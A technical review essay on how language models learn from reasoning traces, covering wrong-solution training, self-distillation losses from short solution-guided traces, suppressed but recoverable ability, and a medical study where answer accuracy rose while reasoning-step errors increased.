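Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Shape of Thought* that wrong solutions are useful because most of their steps are right. Suppose that each solution has 20 steps, that each step has a 90% chance of being right, and that a single wrong step spoils the answer. Then 12% of the solutions will reach the right answer. The other 88% will average 2.3 wrong steps each, so about 89% of their steps will be right. A developer who discards these solutions loses far more right steps than wrong ones.

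A right answer also doesn't guarantee good steps. The researchers read ten right and ten wrong solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT, the model that wrote most of their training text. Six of the wrong ones had only minor problems, while four of the right ones were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model counted the ways to choose four courses by splitting them into overlapping cases, and reached the right total, 9, by chance. Ten solutions of each kind are too few for a reliable estimate, but the examples show that sorting solutions by whether their answers are right doesn't cleanly separate good reasoning from bad.

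The students' accuracy depended heavily on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on correct human solutions, 38% after training on Gemma-2-27B-IT's right solutions and 40% after training on its wrong ones. On Countdown, where the student has to combine given numbers to hit a target exactly, wrong solutions gave only 16%, compared with 36% for right ones. The untrained model scored about zero without examples, so even the wrong solutions taught it something. But one bad operation is enough to miss the target, and here correct training text was worth 20 points. (Chandra and colleagues report each student's best test score at any point in training, which makes all these figures somewhat optimistic.)

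They then had Gemma-2-27B-IT write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct solutions. As the flawed share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Training on ordinary wrong solutions had given 19%. So errors in the training text matter, and ordinary wrong solutions help because much of their content is correct.

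If student models memorized the errors in their training text, they should do worst on the problems they trained on. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, which solved 13.1% of its training problems before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, and 36.4% after training on right ones. Wrong solutions to the same problem probably go wrong in different places but repeat the same sound steps, and a student learns best what recurs. Adding wrong solutions even helped when right ones were scarce. A smaller student trained on 512 right solutions averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests, and 26.4% when five times as many wrong solutions were added. Part of that gain may come from training on six times as much text.

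### Closeness to the student's own writing

Chandra and colleagues' second explanation is that a student model learns more easily from text similar to what it would write itself. They measured similarity by the student's loss at the start of training. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B's starting loss was 0.86 for human solutions, 0.57 for Gemma-2-27B-IT's right solutions and 0.58 for its wrong ones. The human solutions were all correct, but training on them gave the lowest accuracy of the three, 17%.

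To test this explanation, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter version. This is good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence that closeness is the reason. The paraphrases lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop in loss of 0.03. The gap in starting loss between human and model-written solutions was nearly ten times as large, though the two figures may not have been calculated in quite the same way. The fully flawed solutions, with a starting loss of 0.59, were also as close to the student's own writing as the correct ones, but they gave the worst results.

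Closeness explains even less about why one model's traces work better than another's. In Li, Xi and colleagues' experiments, student models fitted R1's traces better than gpt-oss-120b's but learned less from them. The researchers attributed this to R1's tendency to jump between ideas. Randomly removing steps from gpt-oss-120b's traces made the students trained on them much worse, while removing steps from R1's traces made little difference and sometimes helped. When the researchers instead dropped the R1 traces that branched most often, average accuracy over five tests rose by 3.6 points. This supports the view that form matters, though more changes of direction aren't always better.

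In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) traced individual sentences in distilled students' answers. They computed each sentence's probability in the same context under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences don't count as unlikely just because of their length. They sorted the sentences into four groups.

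| Origin | Probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Shared | All three are nearly equal |
| Teacher | The teacher's is clearly higher than the original student's |
| Student | The original student's is clearly higher than the teacher's |
| Boosted | Teacher and original student are close, but distillation changed the probability, usually upwards |

Suppose the teacher gives "Let me try small cases" a probability of 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.3. It is then a teacher sentence. If the teacher and the original student both give it about 0.4 and the distilled student gives it 0.7, it is a boosted sentence.

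On questions outside the training set, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output of three distilled models on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyze the question and plan. In the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, teacher sentences were also more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones, and the reverse was true of boosted sentences. Distillation therefore also strengthened harmful habits. The link between teacher sentences and correct answers could partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since easy questions might lead to more of both.

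A training experiment gives stronger evidence. For each question, Liu and colleagues compared several answers by the same teacher and chose the one with the most teacher sentences. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice. Choosing the answer closest to the student's own writing did worse than their method in all four main comparisons, and worse than a random choice in two. Their method counts sentences, so it also favors long answers. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the closest text is best. Perhaps familiar wording makes a trace easier to learn from, but the student also needs unfamiliar reasoning steps to learn something new.

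### Ability the student already had

If form brings out existing ability, a student should improve even when its training problems are too easy to teach it anything new. Yu and colleagues selected 444 problems that Qwen3-8B-Base could already solve in at least seven of eight tries, and 643 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Training on solutions to these problems improved the students' scores on other tests. The training didn't need many different problems either. With the total number of attempted solutions fixed, 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as 16,000 with four each.

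Li, Cao and colleagues found two more pieces of evidence for this. LoRA, a method that changes fewer than 5% of a model's parameters, worked about as well as full training, although earlier research had found it much weaker for teaching knowledge. Across their student models, training on long traces also gave about the same accuracy as letting the untrained model try 2 to 16 times and counting a problem as solved if any try was right. So the untrained models could already solve many of these problems, but not reliably. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved few of the problems even with eight tries, also gained little from training.

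A model trained from scratch has no such ability to bring out. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models with 124 million parameters on computer-generated word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. The table shows the share of correct answers. A model that always answers zero would score about 15%.

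| Training text | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid traces | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Traces with the opening sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 83.9 |
| Valid traces from other problems | 81.7 | 16.5 |
| Answers without traces | 87.6 | 18.0 |

Traces from other problems had perfect form, being readable and consistent, but the models did no better with them than with no traces at all. Matching these traces to the right number of operations made no real difference. The scrambled traces had worse form, because about a fifth of their tokens were in random order. Those tokens were still the names and values of the problem in question, though, and the models did as well with the scrambled traces as with valid ones. For these models, relevant content mattered more than good form.

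Not all results from models trained from scratch support the idea that form draws out ability but doesn't create it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces unrelated to the problems they were paired with. These models performed about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The task was finding paths through mazes, which may depend less on written intermediate results than a long chain of arithmetic does, but that is a guess.

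Nearly all the gains that support the third view are in the accuracy of final answers, which does not show that the steps are sound. Puduppully and colleagues trained models only on valid reasoning traces, yet on the hardest problems 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid traces. In medicine, Jiang and colleagues found that a distilled student model's answers improved while its individual steps became less reliable.

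### When false answers do harm

An older experiment seems to contradict the claim that errors matter little. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each multiple-choice question, ChatGPT explained the right answer and wrote a false explanation for a randomly chosen wrong one. For programming tasks, Cho made false answers by swapping in the solution to another task. With this dataset, called FACO, Cho could control exactly how much of the training text was false. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, first averaged over all tests and then for MMLU alone.

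| Share of false answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tests | 57.0 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 45.7 |
| MMLU | 57.5 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 49.3 | 19.7 |

The training text accounts for part of the difference from the later studies. A wrong mathematical solution usually contains many sound steps before its answer, but a FACO explanation justifies a false answer from the start, so it contains few correct steps. When Cho asked the fully corrupted model which planet people live on, it chose the Sun and gave the Sun's size as a reason.

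The false answers also all push the model away from the right option. If 75% of the training answers to a four-option question are false, the right option appears 25% of the time, as does each wrong one. With fewer false answers, the right option is the most common. At 100% it never appears, so the model fits the training data best by avoiding it. This matches the steep drop in MMLU scores between 75% and 100%. It resembles the drop seen when every digit was random, except that here the model could learn to avoid right answers.

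The final MMLU score, 19.7%, is below the 25% expected from guessing. To score that low, a model must recognize some right answers and reject them. If it did so on a share a of the questions and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

0.25 × (1 − a) = 0.197

so a would be about 21%. LLaMA 1, the weaker predecessor, ended at about the level of guessing, perhaps because it recognized fewer right answers in the first place.

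Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on true answers. On most tests, it recovered much but not all of what it had lost. Twenty thousand examples could hardly have retaught the model all those facts, so the false training had probably left much of its knowledge intact but taught it not to use that knowledge.

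## The case that an ill-fitting style suppresses ability the model still has

Cho's false answers probably taught a model not to use knowledge it still had. According to the fourth view, even entirely correct text can lower a model's scores, with little loss of ability, by teaching it to reason in a style that does not suit it. To support this view, an experiment has to show both that the style of the text lowered the scores and that the model still has the ability, and few experiments do.

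### A teacher with the solution in its prompt

The most striking case of harm from correct text comes from self-distillation. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, describe the method as follows. The model writes an answer to a question. At each position t, pₜ(a) is the probability that it gives to token a after the question and the text so far. The same model gives that token probability qₜ(a) when its prompt also contains extra information, such as a correct solution. The loss is

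L = Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) · log(pₜ(a) / qₜ(a)).

Training changes p and treats q as fixed. (The experiments used a symmetric relative of this formula, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.)

Suppose that a model working on the counting problem has just written, correctly, that the numbers in both groups are the multiples of 12. Without the solution, it gives 0.3 to "Wait" as the next word and 0.7 to "So". With the solution, it gives 0.02 and 0.98. This position adds

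0.3 · log(0.3/0.02) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.98) ≈ 0.58

to the loss, and training makes "Wait" less likely. A check was unnecessary here, but on another problem the model will have written the equivalent of 24, and then it will need the habit it has just unlearned.

Kim and colleagues found that teacher and student disagreed more than usual at words of doubt. The average divergence was 0.076 over all frequent tokens, about twice that at the most common form of "Wait", and nearly seven times that at one form of "Hmm". But words of doubt are only modestly concentrated where divergence is highest. According to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), among uncertain positions where the student's probability exceeded the teacher's, the tenth with the largest divergence contained 15.6% of the words of doubt, compared with 10% if they were evenly spread.

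Kim and colleagues tested how the prompt affects the writing of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 100 math problems that the model solved in one to four of eight tries. They counted ten words of doubt: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

| What the prompt contained besides the question | Correct | Tokens | Words of doubt | Per 1,000 tokens |
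| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with its full trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When given the full solution, the model used a twentieth as many words of doubt. Most of that drop came from length, since its answers were a seventh as long and words of doubt were still a third as frequent per token. When given only the written-up solution, it reasoned for almost as long as with no help, so having the answer was not enough to make it brief. The short traces seem to summarize an exploration already in the prompt, which the model did not have to repeat.

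### Training on the short traces

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 7B model on 800 correct answers that it had written itself. The model wrote one training set from prompts with the full solution and the other from prompts with only the question.

| Training text | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| 800 answers written without help (about 12,000 tokens each) | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
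| 800 answers written with the solution (about 2,000 tokens each) | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The student copied a way of writing that works only when the writer already has the solution. The drop cannot be explained by errors in the final answers, because both sets contained only correct ones, or by an unfamiliar author, because the model had written all of the text itself.

Kim and colleagues also compared SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation, with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of answers scoring above the average for their question. GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO lowered it by about 40%, and by less when the solution in the prompt came without its trace. Accuracy also fell by about 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate, but a lower rate only slowed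 the decline. Updating the teacher along with the student worsened the decline, presumably because a more confident student then became a more confident teacher.

The same method, SDPO, had worked well on chemistry questions, raising scores faster than GRPO while making answers much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions were of the same six types. The mathematics set had 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems came from other sources.

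The researchers tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematical problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training set, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME 2024 and MATH500, SDPO hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. So a model can express less doubt with little loss of accuracy on problems it has practiced, but it does worse on unfamiliar ones. However, chemistry questions differ from competition mathematics in more than variety, and may need less searching for a method.

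Shorter answers did not always hurt in mathematics. With thinking mode off, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023, an easier competition, while halving the length of its answers. GRPO raised it by about 36 points with much longer answers.

### Words of doubt and lost exploration

These losses need not conflict with Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that removing every "wait" and similar phrase from the training traces lowered the score by only about 3 points. Those traces stayed long and kept their checks, whereas solution-guided traces lack much of the exploration itself. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted whole reasoning steps, their student fell below its starting score, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result.

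Li, Cao and colleagues also used a different kind of student, an ordinary 32B chat model that was only beginning to learn long reasoning. Kim and colleagues' 7B model already depended on long reasoning, so it had more of that ability to lose.

Kim and colleagues also penalized the words directly. GRPO assigns every token in an answer an advantage, A, which is positive if the answer scored above average. Wherever one of the ten words appeared, they replaced A with

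min(A, −0.5)

so that training made the word less likely even in a correct answer. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was milder than with SDPO. Kim and colleagues call this causal evidence that suppressing expressions of uncertainty does harm. It is, but it does not show that the words do the work. A model that no longer writes "wait" also has fewer occasions to write the check that would have come next, whereas deleting the word from a finished trace leaves the check in place.

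Another of their experiments suggests that exploration matters more than a doubtful tone. They told the teacher to reason in full detail and to include as much uncertainty as it could. Its answers had 31.4 words of doubt in 3,098 tokens, or about 10 per 1,000, more than twice the rate of the ordinary guided answers and not far below the unguided rate of 14. But the answers were still less than a quarter of the unguided length, with most of the exploration missing, and training with this prompt still lowered accuracy substantially.

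A short trace can leave out a necessary step, as it did on one AIME problem. The problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The SDPO model worked out that each column's digits must add up to 9 and the top row's digits must add up to 8, but it then left out the top-row condition and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checked its work against the example in the question, which satisfies both conditions and so could not expose the mistake. The GRPO model kept the condition, tried several arrangements and got the correct answer of 45.

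Length and exploration therefore explain the gap between the two studies better than vocabulary does, although no experiment here settles the matter. Settling it would require training the same student model on each of two sets of equal-length traces, one with exploration but no words of doubt, and the other with words of doubt but no real exploration. The damage also seems to come more from lost structure than from altered style, and it extended beyond the model's writing to its next-token probabilities. In the 7B model, the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 0.378 to 0.248 under SDPO and rose slightly under GRPO.

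Later work has tried to keep the exploration. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) pushes the student away from the solution-guided teacher at uncertain tokens and towards it at confident ones. It reports the best average over six mathematics tests, with the largest gains on the hardest. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a related form of self-distillation keeps raising the student's entropy until useful exploration turns into a lasting mismatch with the teacher.

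### Answers from another model

A model's reasoning can also get worse when it trains on text that contains hardly any reasoning. In experiments from May 2026, researchers trained student models on other models' answers to everyday chat questions, then tested them on subjects the training had not covered. Scores on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option, mostly held steady. But some students did much worse on MATH500 and on olympiad problems, and the losses were largest on the hardest questions. Removing the few mathematical questions from the chat data made no difference.

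The researchers' explanation is that the students had picked up another model's habits of reasoning and used them badly. After training on a small Llama model's answers, for instance, Qwen models stopped writing mathematics in their usual format. The researchers also examined several other explanations.

- **A weak teacher.** Answers by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students, also did damage.
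- **Surprising text.** The perplexity of the training text was only weakly related to the loss. Lists of three-digit numbers were harder to predict than chat answers but did much less harm.
- **General damage to the model.** When a label in the prompt marked the other model's answers during training, students later got worse only when that label was present.

Student models lost little or no mathematical ability when they trained on their own answers written in the voice of a pirate. The harm from training on another model's text therefore probably comes from how that model orders and develops its steps, rather than from its tone.

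*On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a different reason why long answers lose the most accuracy. A student model trained only on a teacher's text has not learned to recover from its own mistakes, so one mistake leads to others. Even without that effect, a small rise in the error rate matters more in long answers. If the chance of an error rises from 0.5% to 1% per step, a one-step answer is barely affected, but the chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls from 61% to 37%. Intact MMLU scores are therefore weak evidence that only the manner of reasoning changed. The result with labeled prompts is better evidence, because a permanent rise in the error rate should have appeared with or without the label.

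de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the explanation with the content held more nearly constant. GPT-4.1 wrote answers meant to teach Qwen3.5-4B a new trait, such as concern for animal welfare. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrote them to bring out the reasons. Students kept more of their accuracy on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, when they trained on their own rewrites. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it too, while those by a larger Qwen model preserved it about as well as the student's. The strength of the rewriting model evidently mattered less than its likeness to the student.

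However, training on the students' own rewrites instilled the new trait less strongly, and it may have preserved accuracy partly because it changed the model less.

### Rewriting text to suit the student

If a text's style can make it less useful for training, a developer should be able to keep the content and change the style. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, did this with mathematical solutions. Their main student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tried 100,000 problems and solved about 34,000. The researchers kept one correct solution to each solved problem, and also had GPT-5.2 refine these solutions or write new ones. A reward model, which scores how good a solution appears, gave higher scores to GPT-5.2's work, but the student learned more from its own solutions.

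Finally, they told the refining model to correct errors while imitating the student's way of writing, a method they call Style-Aligned Refinement. They tried this with GPT-5.2 and with a 72B Qwen model. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests, and perplexity measured with the student before training.

| Training text | Reward score | Perplexity | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
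| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's own solutions | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| The same, refined by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Solutions from the original dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| New solutions by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| Style-aligned, GPT-5.2 | 1.81 | 1.78 | – | 38.2 |
| Style-aligned, Qwen 72B | 1.37 | 1.46 | – | 39.1 |

The paradox depends partly on the training method. GPT-5.2's new solutions were the least familiar text, yet ordinary fine-tuning on them worked slightly better than on the student's own solutions. The main results use dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability p that the student gives it. This reduces the strength of a token's training signal from 1 − p to p(1 − p), so at p = 0.05 it falls from 0.95 to about 0.05. Because the method gives so little weight to tokens the student rates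 as unlikely, it is bound to favor text close to the student's own writing.

The 3-point lead over the refined solutions is also uneven. Two thirds of it comes from one test, Minerva Math, and the lead ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points with other training settings.

The style-aligned solutions by GPT-5.2 are the best evidence in the study. The same model refined the same solutions under different instructions, and accuracy rose from 34.1 to 38.2. In the ordinary refinement, GPT-5.2 had packed the symbols together and dropped spaces and linking words. But closeness to the student may not explain the gain. Perplexity fell only from 1.85 to 1.78, and a judge rated the style-aligned versions less faithful to the content of the student's original solutions than the ordinary refinements were. The style-aligned versions also beat the student's own solutions, which had a much lower perplexity, so the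 corrections probably helped as well.

A trace length that suits one student model can be wrong for another. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 problems. The reasoning model QwQ wrote the long traces, and an ordinary Qwen model of the same size wrote the short ones. In a separate comparison, a 72B and a 3B model wrote the solutions. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the Qwen students.

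| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap and report it in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence on teacher size is clear only for the very smallest students. A 3B student trained on one long trace for every four short ones scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone, so small models can use some long reasoning.

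Short traces hurt the performance of Kim and colleagues' student, while these small students learned less from long ones. Both results fit the idea that training text should suit the model that learns from it. But the small models may have lacked the ability to follow long reasoning, rather than having an ability that the traces suppressed. Consistent with this, the difference in performance between training on long and short traces was much smaller for a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics than for a general model of the same size.

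In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) took 5,000 coding examples written by a strong teacher, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and replaced only the reasoning, keeping the answers. Wang trained a Qwen model to reconstruct the reasoning behind Qwen's own answers, then used it to write new reasoning traces for Fable's answers. Wang then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on either Fable's original traces or the new ones. On two programming tests, the new traces raised its score from 64.6% to 68.3% (HumanEval+) and from 52.4% to 59.5% (MBPP+) compared with the originals.

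The model that wrote the traces was given the answers, like the teacher in self-distillation, but its traces were still useful. It had been trained to write the kind of reasoning that comes before an answer is known, so access to the answer does not necessarily make a trace useless.

The comparison uses only one training run per condition. On HumanEval+, the student trained on Fable's traces scored 66.5% at one checkpoint, 33.5% at a later one and 64.6% at the end, so a lead of 3.7 points is hard to trust. The lead on MBPP+ held at all five checkpoints. A familiar style is not enough, because training on traces and answers by Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the student's own family, gave scores of only 47.0% and 24.6%. Wang acknowledges that the experiments do not isolate style from the other differences between the traces.

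### Ability that comes back

None of these rewriting experiments shows that a model still has an ability it seems to have lost, because a student model that learns less from one text than from another may not have lost any ability. Kim and colleagues measured a large loss but did not try to reverse it, so the claim that their model could still solve the problems remains an inference.

In the May 2026 experiments, mathematical accuracy usually returned quickly when the damaged students were trained briefly on chat answers about subjects unrelated to the tests, which the same models had written before the damage. Starting an answer with some of the undamaged model's text also helped. In a larger experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on text by Claude and found that mixing in the student's own answers to general questions preserved most of its GPQA accuracy. Claude Sonnet's answers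 to the same questions did not have this effect, so the benefit did not come from general practice alone.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions. One copy saw 4,480 solutions once each, and the other saw 579 solutions about eight times each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After twenty harsh updates on everyday instructions, the copy that had seen repeated solutions fell to 59.3%, while the other stayed at 94.7%. Sheikh had decided in advance that he would call the ability suppressed rather than lost if five updates of reasoning training closed three quarters of the gap. They closed 98% of it, using 160 examples in all.

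Those examples were mathematical, so they could have taught the model something new. Sheikh therefore tried twenty updates on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. These updates also closed 98% of the gap. A few hundred such answers cannot teach a model to solve competition problems, so the ability must have survived the harsh training.

A failed attempt to recover an ability does not prove that the ability is lost, because the method may have been too weak. Before retraining the model, Sheikh added "Wait" whenever it stopped early. This recovered 41% of the lost accuracy, but only 6.5% after an even harsher kind of training. By the criterion he had set for that test, the ability was lost, but the later retraining showed that the model still had it. The small effect of adding "Wait" is also further evidence that the word does little unless the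 model goes on to do something useful.

Recovery was easier in Sheikh's experiments because he used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. In the May experiments, the Qwen students recovered fully even when training had changed all of their weights, but a 70B Llama model recovered only partly. The result also may not extend to recently learned skills. Sheikh taught the model an efficient way to multiply in base 7, which it previously could not do within the allowed length. The same harsh training removed that skill no matter how he had taught it, and he did not test whether it would come back.

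Suppressed ability is also easy to overlook because scores on the subject of the new training may rise at the same time. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on chemistry answers without reasoning traces, soon stopped producing valid ones while its accuracy in chemistry improved. Someone who deploys such a model without further training gets little benefit from the reasoning it could still do.

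## Whether better answers mean better reasoning

Suppose a medical exam question describes a man who wakes with a red, swollen and very painful big toe. A model answers that he has gout, because gout often starts in the big toe and is caused by crystals of calcium pyrophosphate. The diagnosis is right, but the second reason is false. Gout comes from urate crystals, and calcium pyrophosphate causes a related disease called pseudogout. The response would still get full marks if it were graded only on the diagnosis.

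The four views begin to differ on such cases. If problem-solving ability comes from the form of the reasoning, a student model whose answers improve after distillation should also reason better, or at least no worse. If imitation mostly copies style, the student's answers could improve while the steps behind them only sound more expert.

### The medical audit

Jiang and colleagues scored both the answers and the reasoning steps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for the training questions in MedQA, a set of four-option questions from American medical licensing exams. On 1,273 test questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% when it answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token. When it answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was scored, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. Its expected calibration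 error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.096 to 0.034.

The researchers then split one trace per question into steps. They gave a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the answer key and a single step, and asked it whether the step contained a factual error, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence. The step error rate rose from 30.6% before distillation to 50.3% after. The teacher's traces had a step error rate of 17.3%, so the student's steps became less accurate while it imitated a more accurate model.

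The table shows how the result varied by judge and method. The figures come from the first 500 test questions, except those in the first row and the clinician's row.

| Judge and method | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.6, all test questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6, answer key hidden | 28.8% | 46.2% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6, tone and layout swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% | – |
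| Kimi-K2.6, traces cut into groups of sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| A clinician, 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The absolute rates are plainly unreliable. For the untrained student they range from 9.7% to 60.1%, and Kimi flagged the teacher's steps seven times as often as the clinician did. The difference between before and after is firmer. Suppose that a judge flags a share s of the false steps and, by mistake, a share f of the sound ones. If a share e of the steps is really false, the measured rate is

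m = f + (s − f) · e

and the difference between two models is (s − f) · (e₂ − e₁). With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, true rates of 20% and 35% would appear as 32% and 41%. Both figures are too high and the gap is too small, but the judge still ranks the two models correctly.

This reasoning fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's writing than on the other's. The untrained student often wrote numbered outlines, while the distilled one wrote smoother prose. The researchers therefore had Kimi rewrite the outlines as prose and the prose as outlines, but the gap remained. Kimi also checked that the rewriting preserved the content and then judged the results, so anything Kimi consistently overlooks could have gone unnoticed at all three stages. Comparing steps of similar length reduced the gap only from 19.8 points to 17.4.

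Hiding the answer key from the judge had a larger effect on steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis. When the judge could see the key, the error rate for these steps roughly doubled, from 31.1% to 61.8%. With the key hidden, it rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, a change that chance could explain. A judge that can see the answer probably marks some reasonable hypotheses as errors because they turned out to be wrong.

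The other judges' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B left between 61% and 76% of the steps undecided. If all of those steps count as correct, the gaps shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. For Kimi, the gap stays at about 18 points however the undecided steps are counted.

The clinician, who did not know which model had written each step, mostly flagged substantive medical falsehoods. The clinician's ranking supports Kimi's, but 150 steps are too few to establish the decline on their own. If 50 came from each model, the margin of error on the 13-point difference would be about 18 points in a simple random sample. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* suggests that giving the judge an expert-written rationale for comparison is one way to get better absolute rates. With such a rationale, its judge averaged 0.85 precision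 and 0.84 recall against experts' own verdicts.

The error rate can also rise faster than the number of errors. By Kimi's count, the average trace contained 2.4 false steps before distillation and 3.2 after it, while the number of correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. The student made about a third more errors, but much of the rise in the error rate came from its writing fewer correct steps.

### Promoting the second choice

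To examine how answers can improve while the steps get worse, Jiang and colleagues ranked the options for each question by how often the untrained student had chosen them in its 64 attempts. The table shows the right answer's rank before distillation and what happened to the majority vote afterwards.

| Right answer's rank before distillation | Questions | Wrong vote became right | Right vote became wrong | Rise in step error rate |
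| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 951 | – | 40 | 6.0 points |
| Second | 196 | 123 | – | 10.9 points |
| Third | 56 | 21 | – | 19.5 points |
| Fourth | 22 | 8 | – | 13.7 points |
| Never chosen | 48 | 7 | – | 14.8 points |

Of the 159 votes that distillation corrected, 123 were on questions where the right answer had been the second most common, so a small shift was enough to correct them. For example, if 28 of the 64 attempts choose a wrong option, 24 the right one and 12 something else, moving four attempts from the wrong option to the right one corrects the vote, though the chance that a single attempt is right rises by only 6 points. Over all the questions, the share of right attempts rose from 71.4% to 76.2%, about half as much as the accuracy of the majority vote.

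Choosing among four options more reliably takes much less knowledge than writing several true sentences about a disease. The student could learn from the teacher's traces which findings usually point to which diagnosis, and also how an expert explanation sounds, without learning enough medicine to fill in the explanation correctly. This is an interpretation, and the researchers do not identify the cause in the training itself. The rise in errors was not confined to newly solved questions, though, because it appeared at every rank. (Those increases average about 8 points, half of Kimi's average per question, so they probably come from GLM's labels.)

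*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. It finds that rewarding a model for right answers improves its arithmetic by changing which outputs it is most likely to produce, and leaves its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

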